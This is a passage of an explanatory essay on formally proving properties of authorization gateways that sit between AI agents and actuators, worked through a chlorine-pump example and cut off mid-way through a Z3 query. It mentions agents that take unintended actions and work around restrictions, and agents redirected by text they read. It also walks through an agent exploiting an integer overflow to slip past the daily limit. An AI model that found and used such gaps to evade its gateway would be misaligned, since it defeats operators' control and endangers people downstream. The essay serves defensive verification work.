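# Formal verification of authorization gateways between AI agents and actuators

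## What is an authorization gateway, and what does it mean to prove something about it?

An authorization gateway is software that sits between an AI agent and the actuators the agent can operate. An actuator is anything that changes the world when it receives a command, such as a pump, a robot arm or a payment service. The agent is an AI system that proposes commands, and nowadays it usually runs on a large language model. It sends each command to the gateway, which checks the command against a policy, the written rules for which commands may run and in which circumstances. The gateway then either releases the command to the actuator or refuses it.

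A separate check is worth having because agents sometimes do things nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in some cases worked around restrictions. All of the cases had minimal real-world impact.

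Most engineers only test such software. In formal verification, someone states mathematically what the gateway must do and proves that the program does it for every possible input, and a machine checks the proof. Moon and Varshney (2026) argue in *Containment Verification* that nobody can offer such a proof for the learned behaviour of an AI model, but that the software around the model is conventional code, so they verify only that software.

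### A chlorine pump

Suppose an agent controls the chlorine at a waterworks. It can send the command dose(rate, minutes), which makes a pump add chlorine solution at the given rate, in litres an hour, for the given number of minutes. The solution contains 100 grams of chlorine per litre, and the water flows past at Q cubic metres an hour. The policy has four rules, and their numbers are illustrative, not advice on treating water.

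1. The rate is between 0 and 4 L/h.
2. The pump adds at most 30 L of solution a day.
3. A rate above 2 L/h needs an operator's approval, valid once and for that exact command.
4. The added chlorine, 100 × rate / Q in mg/L, never exceeds 4 mg/L.

The gateway always accepts a stop command.

The formula in rule 4 only converts units, since a gram per cubic metre is a milligram per litre. The rules differ in the information the gateway needs to check them. For the rate limit, the command is enough. The daily limit needs a record of earlier doses, and the approval rule needs a record of which approvals the agent has already used. The concentration limit depends on the measured flow. At 100 m³/h, a rate of 4 L/h gives exactly 4 mg/L, but at 60 m³/h the same command gives 6.7 mg/L.

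### From proposal to pump

Suppose the agent proposes an action by emitting the string dose(3, 60). A parser either turns the string into a structured value (action: dose; rate: 3; minutes: 60) or rejects it.

The gateway then checks the command against its policy. A rate of 3 is within the allowed range. An hour at that rate adds 3 L, which would bring today's total to 24 L if the pump has already added 21 L. Because the rate is above 2, the gateway also looks for an unused approval for this exact command, so an approval for dose(3, 90) would not count. The flow meter reads 150 m³/h, so the added chlorine comes to 2 mg/L. All the checks pass, so the gateway marks the approval as spent, adds 3 L to the day's total and releases the command to a driver, a small program that translates it into the signals that make the pump run.

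Some designs use a separate engine to make the decision. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the engine derives "allow" and "deny" from rules written in a logic language, and "deny" overrides "allow" if it derives both.

Authorization covers only the middle of this chain. If a driver read the 3 as litres per minute instead of litres per hour, it would pump sixty times too much, even though the command was correctly authorized. We therefore need a separate argument to show that the command the gateway checked is the one that reaches the actuator.

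*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a path of this kind built for a physics laboratory, where an agent writes scripts that run experiments on trapped ions. The agent can connect only to a safety filter. The filter scans the script for forbidden constructs, such as calls that start other programs on the host computer. It then runs the script in a simulator, which lists every hardware operation the script would perform. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude and voltage with the limits the operator has set for that device. If all are within limits, it issues a single-use token for that exact call and forwards the call to the control server. If a device has no configured limits or the simulator doesn't respond, the filter blocks the call until a human has reviewed it. The agent has no access to the oven that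 supplies the atoms.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator assumes the light detector always counts zero photons. When a script branches on a measurement, the filter therefore checks only one branch. It can verify only scripts whose hardware operations don't depend on what the experiment measures.

Gateways for robots separate two checks that the pump's policy combines. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), one gate checks that an action belongs to the mission an operator signed, another checks that it is safe, and a command must pass both. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026), which deals with excavators, ties each permission to one exact motion and keeps checking while the machine moves. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of a company in this field, describes a gateway that can authorize a command, modify it, block it, fall back to a safe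 action, or escalate to a human. A gateway that can only release or refuse commands is easier to reason about. If it can also modify them, it may send out commands that nobody proposed, and a proof has to cover those too.

### The reference monitor

The idea is half a century older than today's agents. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share, and it had to assume that one of those people was malicious and could run any program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might access, and the allowed operations in the cells.

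Anderson set three requirements for a mechanism that implements this idea. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the user can alter protects nothing. It must always be invoked, because any program that skips the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

Honeywell's GCOS III operating system lacked an adequate reference monitor. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of sorts, but programs called on the operating system for input and output, and the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it had 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

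The monitor has to be small so that its security can be proved. Anderson wanted a proof that the model of the monitor was secure, followed by a demonstration that the real system corresponded to the model, and named "program-proving" as one technique for doing this. From the start, the concept took for granted that the system knows who each user is, that the hardware works, and that guards and locks protect the machine room.

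An AI agent resembles the malicious user, whatever its intentions, because text it reads on a web page or in a log can redirect it. A common shortcut is to write the rules into the prompt, the text that instructs the model. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, find that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements. The model may not follow them, outside text can override them because it reaches the model through the same input, and their effect depends on a neural network that nobody can inspect well enough to verify. The monitor therefore has to be outside the model, and every route to the actuator has to pass through the monitor, a condition known as complete mediation.

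None of this makes the rules sensible. As *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out, a reference monitor takes its policy as a parameter, and the concept doesn't determine what that policy should be. If someone enters a daily limit of 300 L instead of 30 L, a flawless gateway will enforce the 300 L limit, which has no effect because a pump running at 4 L/h all day adds only 96 L.

### The vocabulary of proof

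Proving anything about a gateway requires a mathematical description of it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives a compact one. The system is in some state s. A proposed call t would take it to a new state, Δ(s, t), and a predicate Π labels every state Allow or Block. The monitor holds the call, computes Δ(s, t), and discards both the call and the new state if Π labels that state Block. For the pump, the state would contain the day's total, the unused approvals and the latest flow reading. The rate limit concerns the command more than the state, so Moon and Varshney's broader predicate fits better. Its inputs are the state before, the action, the event that leaves the gateway, and the state after.

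A *specification* is the precise statement that the program must satisfy. "The pump is safe" is too vague to be one. "For every sequence of proposed commands, the volumes released in one day add up to at most 30 litres" comes close, but it still needs to define a day as either midnight to midnight or any 24-hour period. Specifications can also be written for individual actions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives each action a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards.

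An *invariant* is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Let T be the total volume released today and v the volume of the next command. The gateway releases the command only if T + v ≤ 30, and T then becomes T + v. The invariant to prove is T ≤ 30.

- At the start, T = 0, and 0 ≤ 30.
- If the gateway releases the command, the guard has just established that the new total, T + v, is at most 30.
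- If the gateway refuses, T stays as it was, and it was at most 30 already.

This proof works by induction. Each step starts with a total within the limit and ends with one, so the result holds for any number of commands. The proof also does not depend on where v comes from. Moon and Varshney model the AI as a procedure with no body, so the verification tool must account for any action the AI could return. A proof under this model covers every agent, however clever or hostile.

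It doesn't assume that v is positive, either. If the agent sends dose(2, −600), the volume is −20 L and the counter drops by 20. T ≤ 30 still holds, but the agent can now pump 20 L too many. The theorem is still true, but the counter no longer matches the amount of liquid pumped. The parser must therefore accept only non-negative whole numbers of minutes.

Published models of authorization use the same pattern. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proves by induction over events that its modelled system stays safe. Each grant can be used only once because the model records spent identifiers and never removes them. These results apply to the model and do not show that a real approval service keeps the record correctly.

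*Refinement* connects the two. In the proof above, T is a single number, whereas a working gateway would more likely keep a table of doses with their times. A refinement proof shows that the simple model allows everything the detailed system does. It defines how the states correspond (T equals the sum of today's rows), then shows that the starting states correspond and that each step of the program matches a step of the model that preserves the correspondence. The limit on T then also applies to the sum of today's rows. The proof would fail for a program that could release a dose and crash before writing the row, because the model has no step that releases a dose and leaves T unchanged.

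Moon and Varshney proved a refinement theorem for PocketFlow, a small agent-building framework whose interface has only four kinds of action. The theorem covers a state machine that describes how the framework operates, but not the running Python program, with its timing and concurrency.

The *trusted base* is everything that has no proof but must be correct for the result to hold in practice. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a gateway whose core is compiled code with proofs about it. It lists the rest as the Python code that translates policies and passes calls along, the compiler and its runtime, and the behaviour of the tools. For the robot system in *AuthGuard-R*, the trusted base also includes a clock, a key store and the software that estimates the robot's state. For the chlorine pump, it would include the flow meter, the clock that decides when a new day begins,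 the driver and the policy. A fault in any of these can make the result fail in practice, even if the proof is valid. The agent is not in the trusted base, because the gateway is meant to remove the need to trust it.

### Provers, solvers and model checkers

Three kinds of tool do most of the work, and they differ in what one has to give them.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What it guarantees |
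|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover (Lean, Isabelle, Rocq) | Definitions, a theorem and a proof | Acceptance, or the step that fails | The theorem, in every case it covers, even infinitely many |
| Solver (Z3) | A logical formula | Values that make it true, a report that none exist, or no answer | The answer for that formula, if the solver itself is correct |
| Model checker | A model of the system, usually finite, and a property | Confirmation, or a sequence of steps that breaks the property | The property for that model, sometimes only up to a set number of steps |

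In the theorem prover Lean, with volumes in whole litres, the induction step for the pump's counter looks like this:

```
def step (T v : Nat) : Nat :=
  if T + v ≤ 30 then T + v else T

theorem stays_within (T v : Nat) (h : T ≤ 30) : step T v ≤ 30 := by
  unfold step
  split <;> omega
```

In the proof, `split` separates the released case from the refused one, and `omega` is a built-in procedure that proves simple arithmetic facts. The dose can't be negative because its type, `Nat`, contains only whole numbers from zero up.

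A solver works well for questions about the policy. If we used one to check whether the first three rules already keep the chlorine under 4 mg/L, it would return a counterexample, such as a rate of 2 L/h at a flow of 40 m³/h, which needs no approval and gives 5 mg/L. Dafny, the tool Moon and Varshney used, is a hybrid. People or AI systems write the program together with its specification and invariants, and Dafny turns these into formulas for a solver.

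A model checker could visit all 31 values of the whole-litre counter. Once the state includes approvals for arbitrary commands, there may be infinitely many states, so the search needs a bound. Agenra's Lean proofs about policy changes hold for call sequences of every finite length. Agenra also has a separate bounded search that looks for forbidden sequences in a finite model supplied by the application.

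A proof can be hard to find but easy to check, like the solution to a puzzle, a comparison Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) make in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. The checker can therefore be small, and nobody needs to trust whoever wrote the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues use this in an unusual gateway that runs a command only if the agent attaches a proof to it. They argue that an ordinary policy engine can enforce only rules simple enough to decide on the spot, whereas a gateway that checks proofs can enforce any rule the parties can state precisely, provided the agent can find a proof. The pump's four rules require only arithmetic and bookkeeping, so an ordinary engine can decide them, and one proof about the engine, finished before the agent sends anything, covers every command.

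## What can testing show about a gateway, and what does proof add?

An easier way to gain confidence in the pump's gateway is to send it a great many commands and check whether it ever releases one it should refuse. How much this shows depends on where the test commands come from and who picks the commands once the gateway is in service.

### Counting clean tests

Suppose every command has the same unknown probability p of making the gateway fail, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 3/n, that chance would be about e⁻³, or 5%. So after n clean tests, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. A thousand clean tests give a bound of 0.3%, and lowering the bound to one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests.

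For much safety-critical software, testing long enough to demonstrate the required reliability is infeasible. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

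Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Someone with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. That probability is one half when t equals t₀, so an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first. Anyone who tests for less needs other evidence for the same confidence.

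Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't help enough, because testing finds the most frequent faults first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each showed up only once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the count of clean tests has to restart after every fix.

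A gateway avoids much of this difficulty. Butler and Finelli's formula gives the expected test time as R × K × t / P, where R is the time per test, K is the rate of inputs in service, t is the mission length and P is the tolerated probability of failure. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and nobody can test it much faster than it runs. The pump's agent might send one command a minute, and a gateway that makes a few comparisons might check each command in a microsecond. Testing to the same one-in-a-billion target over ten hours would then take 0.000001 × 600 / 10⁻⁹ seconds, or about a week. Butler and Finelli noted this exception but set it aside because real-time systems rarely combine infrequent inputs with fast tests.

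They also warned that someone has to work out whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made this their main worry. Computers had become fast enough for very long test runs, so the doubts were now about the test equipment and the *oracle*, which supplies the right answers. For the pump, the oracle could be a second program that applies the four rules. If one engineer wrote both programs and misread the approval rule, all three billion tests would still pass.

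Testing every value of a single 64-bit field, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them, would take about 585,000 years at a million tests a second. If the gateway accepts only 41 rates, from 0 to 4 L/h in steps of 0.1, and durations of 1 to 1,440 whole minutes, there are 59,040 possible doses, and testing them all takes a fraction of a second. But whether a dose exceeds the daily limit depends on earlier doses. Trying every sequence of three doses would take six and a half years, and every sequence of four about 385,000 years. The testers could instead try each dose once against each possible daily total, but they would first have to prove that earlier doses affect the decision only through the total.

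### An agent that looks for gaps

Software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli argue that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that its failures have a probability only because the outside world supplies inputs at random. So p depends on the inputs as much as on the gateway. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that reliability measured in one environment doesn't carry over to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a measurement from one to the other.

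An agent chooses its own inputs, so it can send calls that the test suite doesn't include. Suppose the gateway multiplies rate by minutes in 32-bit arithmetic, where a number that reaches 4,294,967,296 wraps round to zero, and then divides by 60 to get litres. The agent sends dose(2, 2147483648). The product is 4,294,967,296, so the gateway computes a volume of zero and adds nothing to the day's total. A rate of 2 needs no approval, and the parser accepts the minutes because they are a non-negative whole number. The pump is then set to run for about four thousand years, delivering 48 L a day against a limit of 30 L.

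Testers who drew three billion commands from the waterworks' records would never see this failure, because no dose in the records lasts longer than a day. Their bound of one failure in a billion commands would be correct, but only for commands like those in the records. An agent that had read the gateway's code could cause the failure on its first attempt. Even an agent without malicious intent has a reason to try unusual values if the daily limit keeps stopping it from reaching a chlorine target.

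Testers should also hunt for gaps. Trying very large numbers is routine and would probably have caught this fault. But the 3/n rule doesn't apply to such tests, because they are not a random sample of what the agent will send. A clean result means only that these testers found nothing with the time and tools they had, and a more capable agent may search better.

In a crude model, let q be the probability that the gateway has no fault that a command could trigger, and let p be the failure rate per ordinary command if it does have one. In ordinary use, the chance of failure per command is (1 − q) × p, and testing can push p very low. Against an agent that finds any fault there is, the chance that the gateway can be beaten is 1 − q, however low p is. Littlewood and Strigini call q the *probability of perfection* and argue that work aimed at showing the absence of bugs is evidence for q, rather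 than for any particular failure rate. This is the main statistical argument for proving properties of a gateway.

However, q is hard to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini's rule assumes that each use of a development method either succeeds or fails, and that the assessor starts with no opinion about the odds. After n successes in a row, it gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the expected chance of success. On track record alone, ten verified gateways with no known fault would justify an expected chance of about 92% for the eleventh. A machine-checked proof of the eleventh is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the specification and the trusted base are right. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, still finds that expensive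 analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are often wrong.

Another option is to have three teams write separate gateways that vote on each command, but programs written by separate teams don't fail independently. If they did, and each gateway failed on one command in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three in a trillion. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli recount, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs and failed on 0.07% of them on average, and they failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, and an agent searching for failures would want those inputs. Three teams could easily pick the same 32-bit type, for example.

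Moon and Varshney sort guarantees into three strengths. An *empirical* guarantee covers the inputs somebody has tried, and the hunt for gaps gives one of this kind. A *distributional* guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and three billion random tests support one with 95% confidence. A *universal* guarantee covers every possible value of an action, and the induction proof about the daily total gives one.

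They apply the same scale to other ways of making agents safe. They rate attacking a model to find its weaknesses and monitoring its written reasoning as empirical, and training it to behave well as at best distributional. They also rate sandboxes as empirical, because a sandbox uses the operating system to confine the agent's program, and engineers audit that system without proving it correct. Their example is Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let a program gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

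"Universal" is relative to the list of actions. If one of the permitted actions is "run any shell command", Moon and Varshney's guarantee puts almost no limit on what the agent can do with it. A proof also depends on how it describes the program. The Lean proof about the pump's counter used `Nat`, whose numbers never wrap round, so it doesn't cover a program that uses 32-bit numbers. A proof about that program has to show that rate × minutes always fits in 32 bits. Here it doesn't, so the proof fails at the multiplication, and the engineer finds the fault without having to think of the number 2,147,483,648.

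### What a test can find that a proof can't

A proof is about a description of the gateway and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini considered a mismatch between that description and reality a more fundamental weakness than mistakes in the proofs themselves, which better tools could reduce. A test runs the compiled program on a real processor with real devices attached. No theorem about the gateway will reveal a driver that confuses litres per hour with litres per minute, but someone who runs the pump into a measuring tank will notice within minutes.

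This is why people who prove properties of their software still test it. Moon and Varshney gave their compiled program both permitted and forbidden actions and checked that it recorded only the permitted ones. The developers of Cedar, an authorization engine, use differential testing to compare the running code with a model they have proved properties of.

Tests can also expose a wrong specification. Suppose the specification defines a day as midnight to midnight. With the right approvals, the agent could pump 30 L between 16:30 and midnight and another 30 L by 07:30. A gateway that meets this specification will allow those 60 L in fifteen hours, but an operator who watches a simulation of that night will probably object.

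A specification can even be empty without anyone noticing. In one of Moon and Varshney's experiments, a language model wrote a safety property about a field that the modelled program never filled in, so the property was trivially true. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three automatic checks meant to catch poor specifications. A test that attempted the forbidden action could have shown the gap.

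### Two projects that did both

In the 1990s a British team built SHOLIS, which warns a ship's crew when conditions are outside the limits for a helicopter to take off or land. Like a gateway, it compares values with limits, but it only gives advice. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) describes how the team wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the program in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada designed for proof. Engineers wrote about 150 proofs about the specification, largely by hand, and colleagues reviewed them. For the code, one tool generated about 9,000 statements to prove, and another proved 6,800 of them automatically. The whole project took 19 person-years, and the team recorded 330 faults.

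An earlier paper on the project, King and colleagues' *The Value of Verification* (1999), gives the share of faults found and the share of effort spent in each phase. For the phases meant to find faults, dividing the share of faults by the share of effort gives a rough measure of efficiency.

| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
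| Tests of the whole system | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Proof about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Integration tests | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Unit tests (of single parts) | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

The proofs about the specification did best by a wide margin, although two teams had already reviewed the document. The people writing them found 50 faults in it, while colleagues writing test cases from it found four with similar effort. King and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely one has to read a specification to prove anything about it. In six cases the proof succeeded, but the person writing it noticed that the specification described the wrong behaviour. A project that leaves its proofs to an AI system, as Moon and Varshney's did, may lose this benefit unless somebody still reads the specification that closely.

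The proofs about the code mostly found rare run-time errors such as overflow, the fault in the pump gateway example above. They also found a path through the program that broke one of its invariants. A developer then put the test installation into a plainly invalid state by pressing a few buttons.

Testing found faults that proof had missed or couldn't detect. Two critical calculations had errors that depended on rounding, which SPARK's proof tools could not reason about precisely. Faults found in system tests often came from the requirements, or from mistakes in translating them into Z. The compiler's optimizer also had a bug, so the team switched it off.

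The table somewhat overstates how effective the specification proofs were, because they came first, when there were the most faults to find. It understates the code proofs, because much of the unit testing was over before most of them began. The data come from one old project, and nobody analysed how serious the faults were. Ladkin (2016) points out in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* that formal techniques have improved since. I would trust the gap between 50 and 4 more than any of the ratios.

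The other well-known case is line 14 of the Paris Metro, which has run without drivers since 1998. Its builder, Matra Transport International, wrote the safety software with the B method, in which developers turn an abstract model into code through a series of proved refinements. The 115,000 lines of B produced 27,800 statements to prove, and the company proved them all. It dropped unit and integration tests and kept only tests of whole functions.

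RATP, the operator, did its own checking. Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, report that its team built separate models of the safety functions and ran more than 5,000 tests in a simulated real-time environment. The team made 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions in three applications. The final release corrected all the safety-critical anomalies. Boulanger and Gallardo don't break the 110 down by cause, but if the proofs were sound, the anomalies presumably lay in the formal model itself or in code outside it.

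The proved code was also generic. The track layout was stored in separate data, and the proofs assumed certain facts about it. RATP checked those data by running the conversion backwards and comparing the result with the original, which uncovered "a great many errors". A gateway is divided the same way, into an engine that can enforce any daily limit and a file that sets the limit at 30 L.

The line's record since then is very good. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* quotes a statement that "not a single malfunction has been noted" since the line opened. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), by CLEARSY, which sells the B tools, describes the software as still safe and reliable after more than 25 years. But the software had been through both Matra's proofs and RATP's tests, so we can't tell from the record what either would have achieved alone.

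### What the certification standards accept

Safety standards give credit for formal proof but don't let it replace all testing. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems and the most relevant of these to a chlorine pump, grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Its 2010 edition highly recommends formal proof at SIL 4, so in practice developers must justify leaving it out. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also highly recommends statistical testing when validating SIL 4 software, even though the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

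European railways used EN 50128, which highly recommended formal proof at SIL 3 and SIL 4. EN 50716 is replacing it, according to the Norwegian edition of the new standard, NEK's *Railway Applications* (2023). ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024) set 30 October 2026 as the date for Slovakia to withdraw EN 50128. According to *EN 50716 Railway Applications*, a summary by Verifysoft, which sells testing tools, the new standard highly recommends dynamic testing and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise at all four levels.

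A draft amendment to EN 50716, published by the Estonian standards body EVS (2026), adds guidance on AI and machine learning but no new requirements, because mature standards for verifying such systems don't yet exist. That gives developers a practical reason to base a safety case on the gateway, since assessors already have rules for conventional software.

In aviation, the supplement DO-333 lets developers use formal analysis instead of some of the tests that compare code with its requirements, provided that the method never accepts a false property and the developer justifies every assumption. The developer must still run tests on the computer that will fly. The equivalent for the pump would be to run the compiled gateway on the waterworks' own controller, with the real driver and pump connected.

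## Which rules are worth proving, and does the written policy express them?

A gateway that can only refuse commands can stop an agent from adding too much chlorine, but it can't make an idle agent add enough. So before proving anything, we need to know which rules a gateway can enforce and which of those would keep the water safe.

### What refusal can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that watches a program step by step, and halts it when the next step would break a rule, can enforce only *safety properties*. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. The daily limit is a safety property, because the total passes 30 L at a definite moment. "The agent eventually responds to every low chlorine reading" is not one. However long the agent has waited, it may still respond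 later, so the monitor never reaches a step at which the rule is definitely broken. A gateway usually refuses a single command and lets the agent continue, but it still can't enforce this rule, because refusing commands can't make the agent respond.

A monitor cannot directly check whether an upload reveals anything about a secret file, because that requires comparing the run with another in which the file held something else, and the monitor sees only one run. Designers instead enforce a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that run shell commands. The monitor attaches a sensitivity label to every file. Suppose an agent may upload report.txt but not the company's inventory. Tether allows it to upload the report. If the agent then copies the inventory into the report and tries the same upload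 again, Tether refuses, because the report now carries the inventory's label.

Tether tracks data flow conservatively. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a data flow between them, even if no data moved. On two benchmarks, it blocked every attack whose actions it could trace and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs.

*Edit Automata* (2005), by Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, describes a more powerful monitor, which may also drop a single action or insert one of its own. Its output must obey the rule, and it must leave a well-behaved program's actions essentially unchanged. Such a monitor can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. For example, if every valve opening must eventually be followed by a pump start, the monitor can hold back the valve command until the agent sends the pump command, then release both. This works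 only if the agent can decide what to do next without seeing the valve open. The monitor could also insert a dose that an idle agent failed to send, but then someone has to prove that the inserted dose is safe.

David Basin and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013), distinguished events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule by prevention only if an event it can only observe can never break the rule in a run that has obeyed it so far. The rule "at least one dose every hour" is a safety property, since a run breaks it at a definite moment, but a gateway can't enforce it by prevention because it can't prevent time from passing.

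The same condition prevents the gateway from enforcing rule 4 of the pump's policy, which requires that the added chlorine never exceed 4 mg/L. If the pump is running at 4 L/h and the flow drops from 100 to 60 m³/h, the concentration rises to 6.7 mg/L without any new command. The gateway can enforce only a weaker rule, that it releases no dose that would exceed 4 mg/L at the latest measured flow. Keeping the water within the limit also requires another mechanism, such as a controller that cuts the dosing rate when the flow falls.

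### Writing a rule at the boundary

For rules that a gateway can enforce, Moon and Varshney write their predicate as Π(s, a, e, s′), where s and s′ are the states before and after the step, a is the agent's action, and e is the event that leaves the gateway. If T is the day's total and Q the latest flow reading, the pump's policy becomes:

```
If e releases dose(r, m):
    a = dose(r, m)
    0 ≤ r ≤ 4
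    T + r·m/60 ≤ 30   and   T′ = T + r·m/60
    100·r/Q ≤ 4
    if r > 2: s holds an approval for dose(r, m), and s′ no longer does
If e releases anything else, or nothing:
    T′ = T, and the approvals stay the same
e releases stop exactly when a = stop
```

The middle clause is there because a refusal is also a step, and a faulty gateway could use up an approval on a dose it then refused. The last line rules out a gateway that satisfies all the other lines by refusing everything.

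The three rules that Moon and Varshney proved for the PocketFlow framework all limit what the agent may do. It may read only files inside its workspace, call only tools on a list, and take at most a fixed number of steps.

Truthfulness can't be written this way. An agent might attach a note claiming that the flow meter is faulty and the water needs more chlorine. A rule can require the note to exist, but whether the note is true depends on the world outside s, a, e and s′. Intent can't be written this way either, for the same reason. Two agents that send the same dose in the same state get the same answer, even if one wants to disinfect the water and the other to find out whether anyone is watching. Moon and Varshney therefore leave truthfulness and deception to methods that study the model itself.

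### From hazards to obligations

The formula above covers the four rules, but they may not be the right four. STPA, a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a systematic way to check. An analyst lists the outcomes to avoid, diagrams who controls what, and considers how each command could lead to one of those outcomes. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists four ways: the controller may fail to give a command that the system needs, give one that causes harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or apply it too long.

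For the pump, the outcomes to avoid are too much chlorine in the water and too little.

| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dose | Water leaves the works without enough chlorine | The rate is too high for the flow | The driver queues the dose and starts it after the flow has dropped | The pump cuts out early, or keeps dosing while the flow falls |
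| stop | The pump keeps running when the flow has dropped | The pump stops while the water still needs chlorine | The stop overtakes the dose it should cancel, and the dose then starts | Not applicable, because a stop has no duration |

The policy deals mainly with doses given wrongly and does little about long ones. Suppose an operator approves dose(3, 600) at the start of a day, when the flow is 150 m³/h. The dose uses exactly 30 L and adds 2 mg/L, so it passes every rule. If the flow falls to 60 m³/h during those ten hours, the pump will add 5 mg/L. A rule setting a maximum duration would shorten the exposure and be easy to prove.

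Refusing commands does not help with the first column. If an agent crashes, or someone persuades it to stay silent, the water goes untreated even though the gateway has released no forbidden command. Refusing stop commands would help little, since the agent can get nearly the same result by sending no further doses. The remedy has to be something other than refusal, perhaps an alarm on low chlorine or a simple controller that keeps a basic dose running while the agent only adjusts it. Refusing a dose also leaves the water without that chlorine, so a safe response to a refusal needs similar planning.

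STPA then negates each unsafe action to get a constraint. These constraints, together with the possible failures along the path from agent to pump, give eight obligations.

| Obligation | What it means for the pump | Where it has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Only permitted commands released | Every released dose met all four rules when the gateway checked it | The gateway's decision |
| Totals respected | The doses released in one day add up to at most 30 L | The gateway's records, including after a restart |
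| Approvals used once | Each approval releases at most one dose, and only the exact dose the operator approved | The gateway and the approval service |
| Command unchanged | The pump runs at the rate and for the minutes that the gateway checked | The gateway's output, the driver and the pump |
| No other route | The pump receives no command that bypassed the gateway | The network, the credentials and the wiring |
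| Physical limit kept | The added chlorine stays at or below 4 mg/L for as long as the pump runs | The pump, the flow meter and the water |
| Stop always available | Every stop reaches the pump within a set time | The whole path, even when other parts have failed |
| Every release logged | The log holds an entry for each dose before the pump starts | The gateway and its storage |

A gateway can meet the first three rules by refusing commands, and the last by holding each dose until it has written the entry. The others depend at least partly on equipment that the gateway's code doesn't control. "Stop always available" is also the only rule that a gateway can break by hanging.

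Obligations can conflict. If the engineers extend the logging rule to every command and the disk fills up, the gateway can't write the entry for a stop, so it must either block the stop or let it through unlogged. Somebody has to decide in advance that a stop doesn't wait for the log.

Moon and Varshney name three ways a deployment like theirs can still fail. The refinement proof may fail, which Dafny reports. Some effect may bypass the gateway. The policy may also leave out something people wanted, and Dafny would not flag the omission.

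### Searching for the request nobody meant to allow

A solver can find many such gaps if an engineer states a requirement separately from the policy. The engineer then has the solver search for a request that the policy permits but the requirement forbids.

Suppose an engineer writes the limits on the rate as two permissions, and the gateway releases a dose if either applies:

1. Permit a dose with a rate of at most 2 L/h.
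2. Permit a dose that an operator has approved.

The requirement is that every released dose has a rate between 0 and 4 L/h. For the solver Z3, the question looks like this:

```
(declare-const rate Real)
(declare-const approved Bool)
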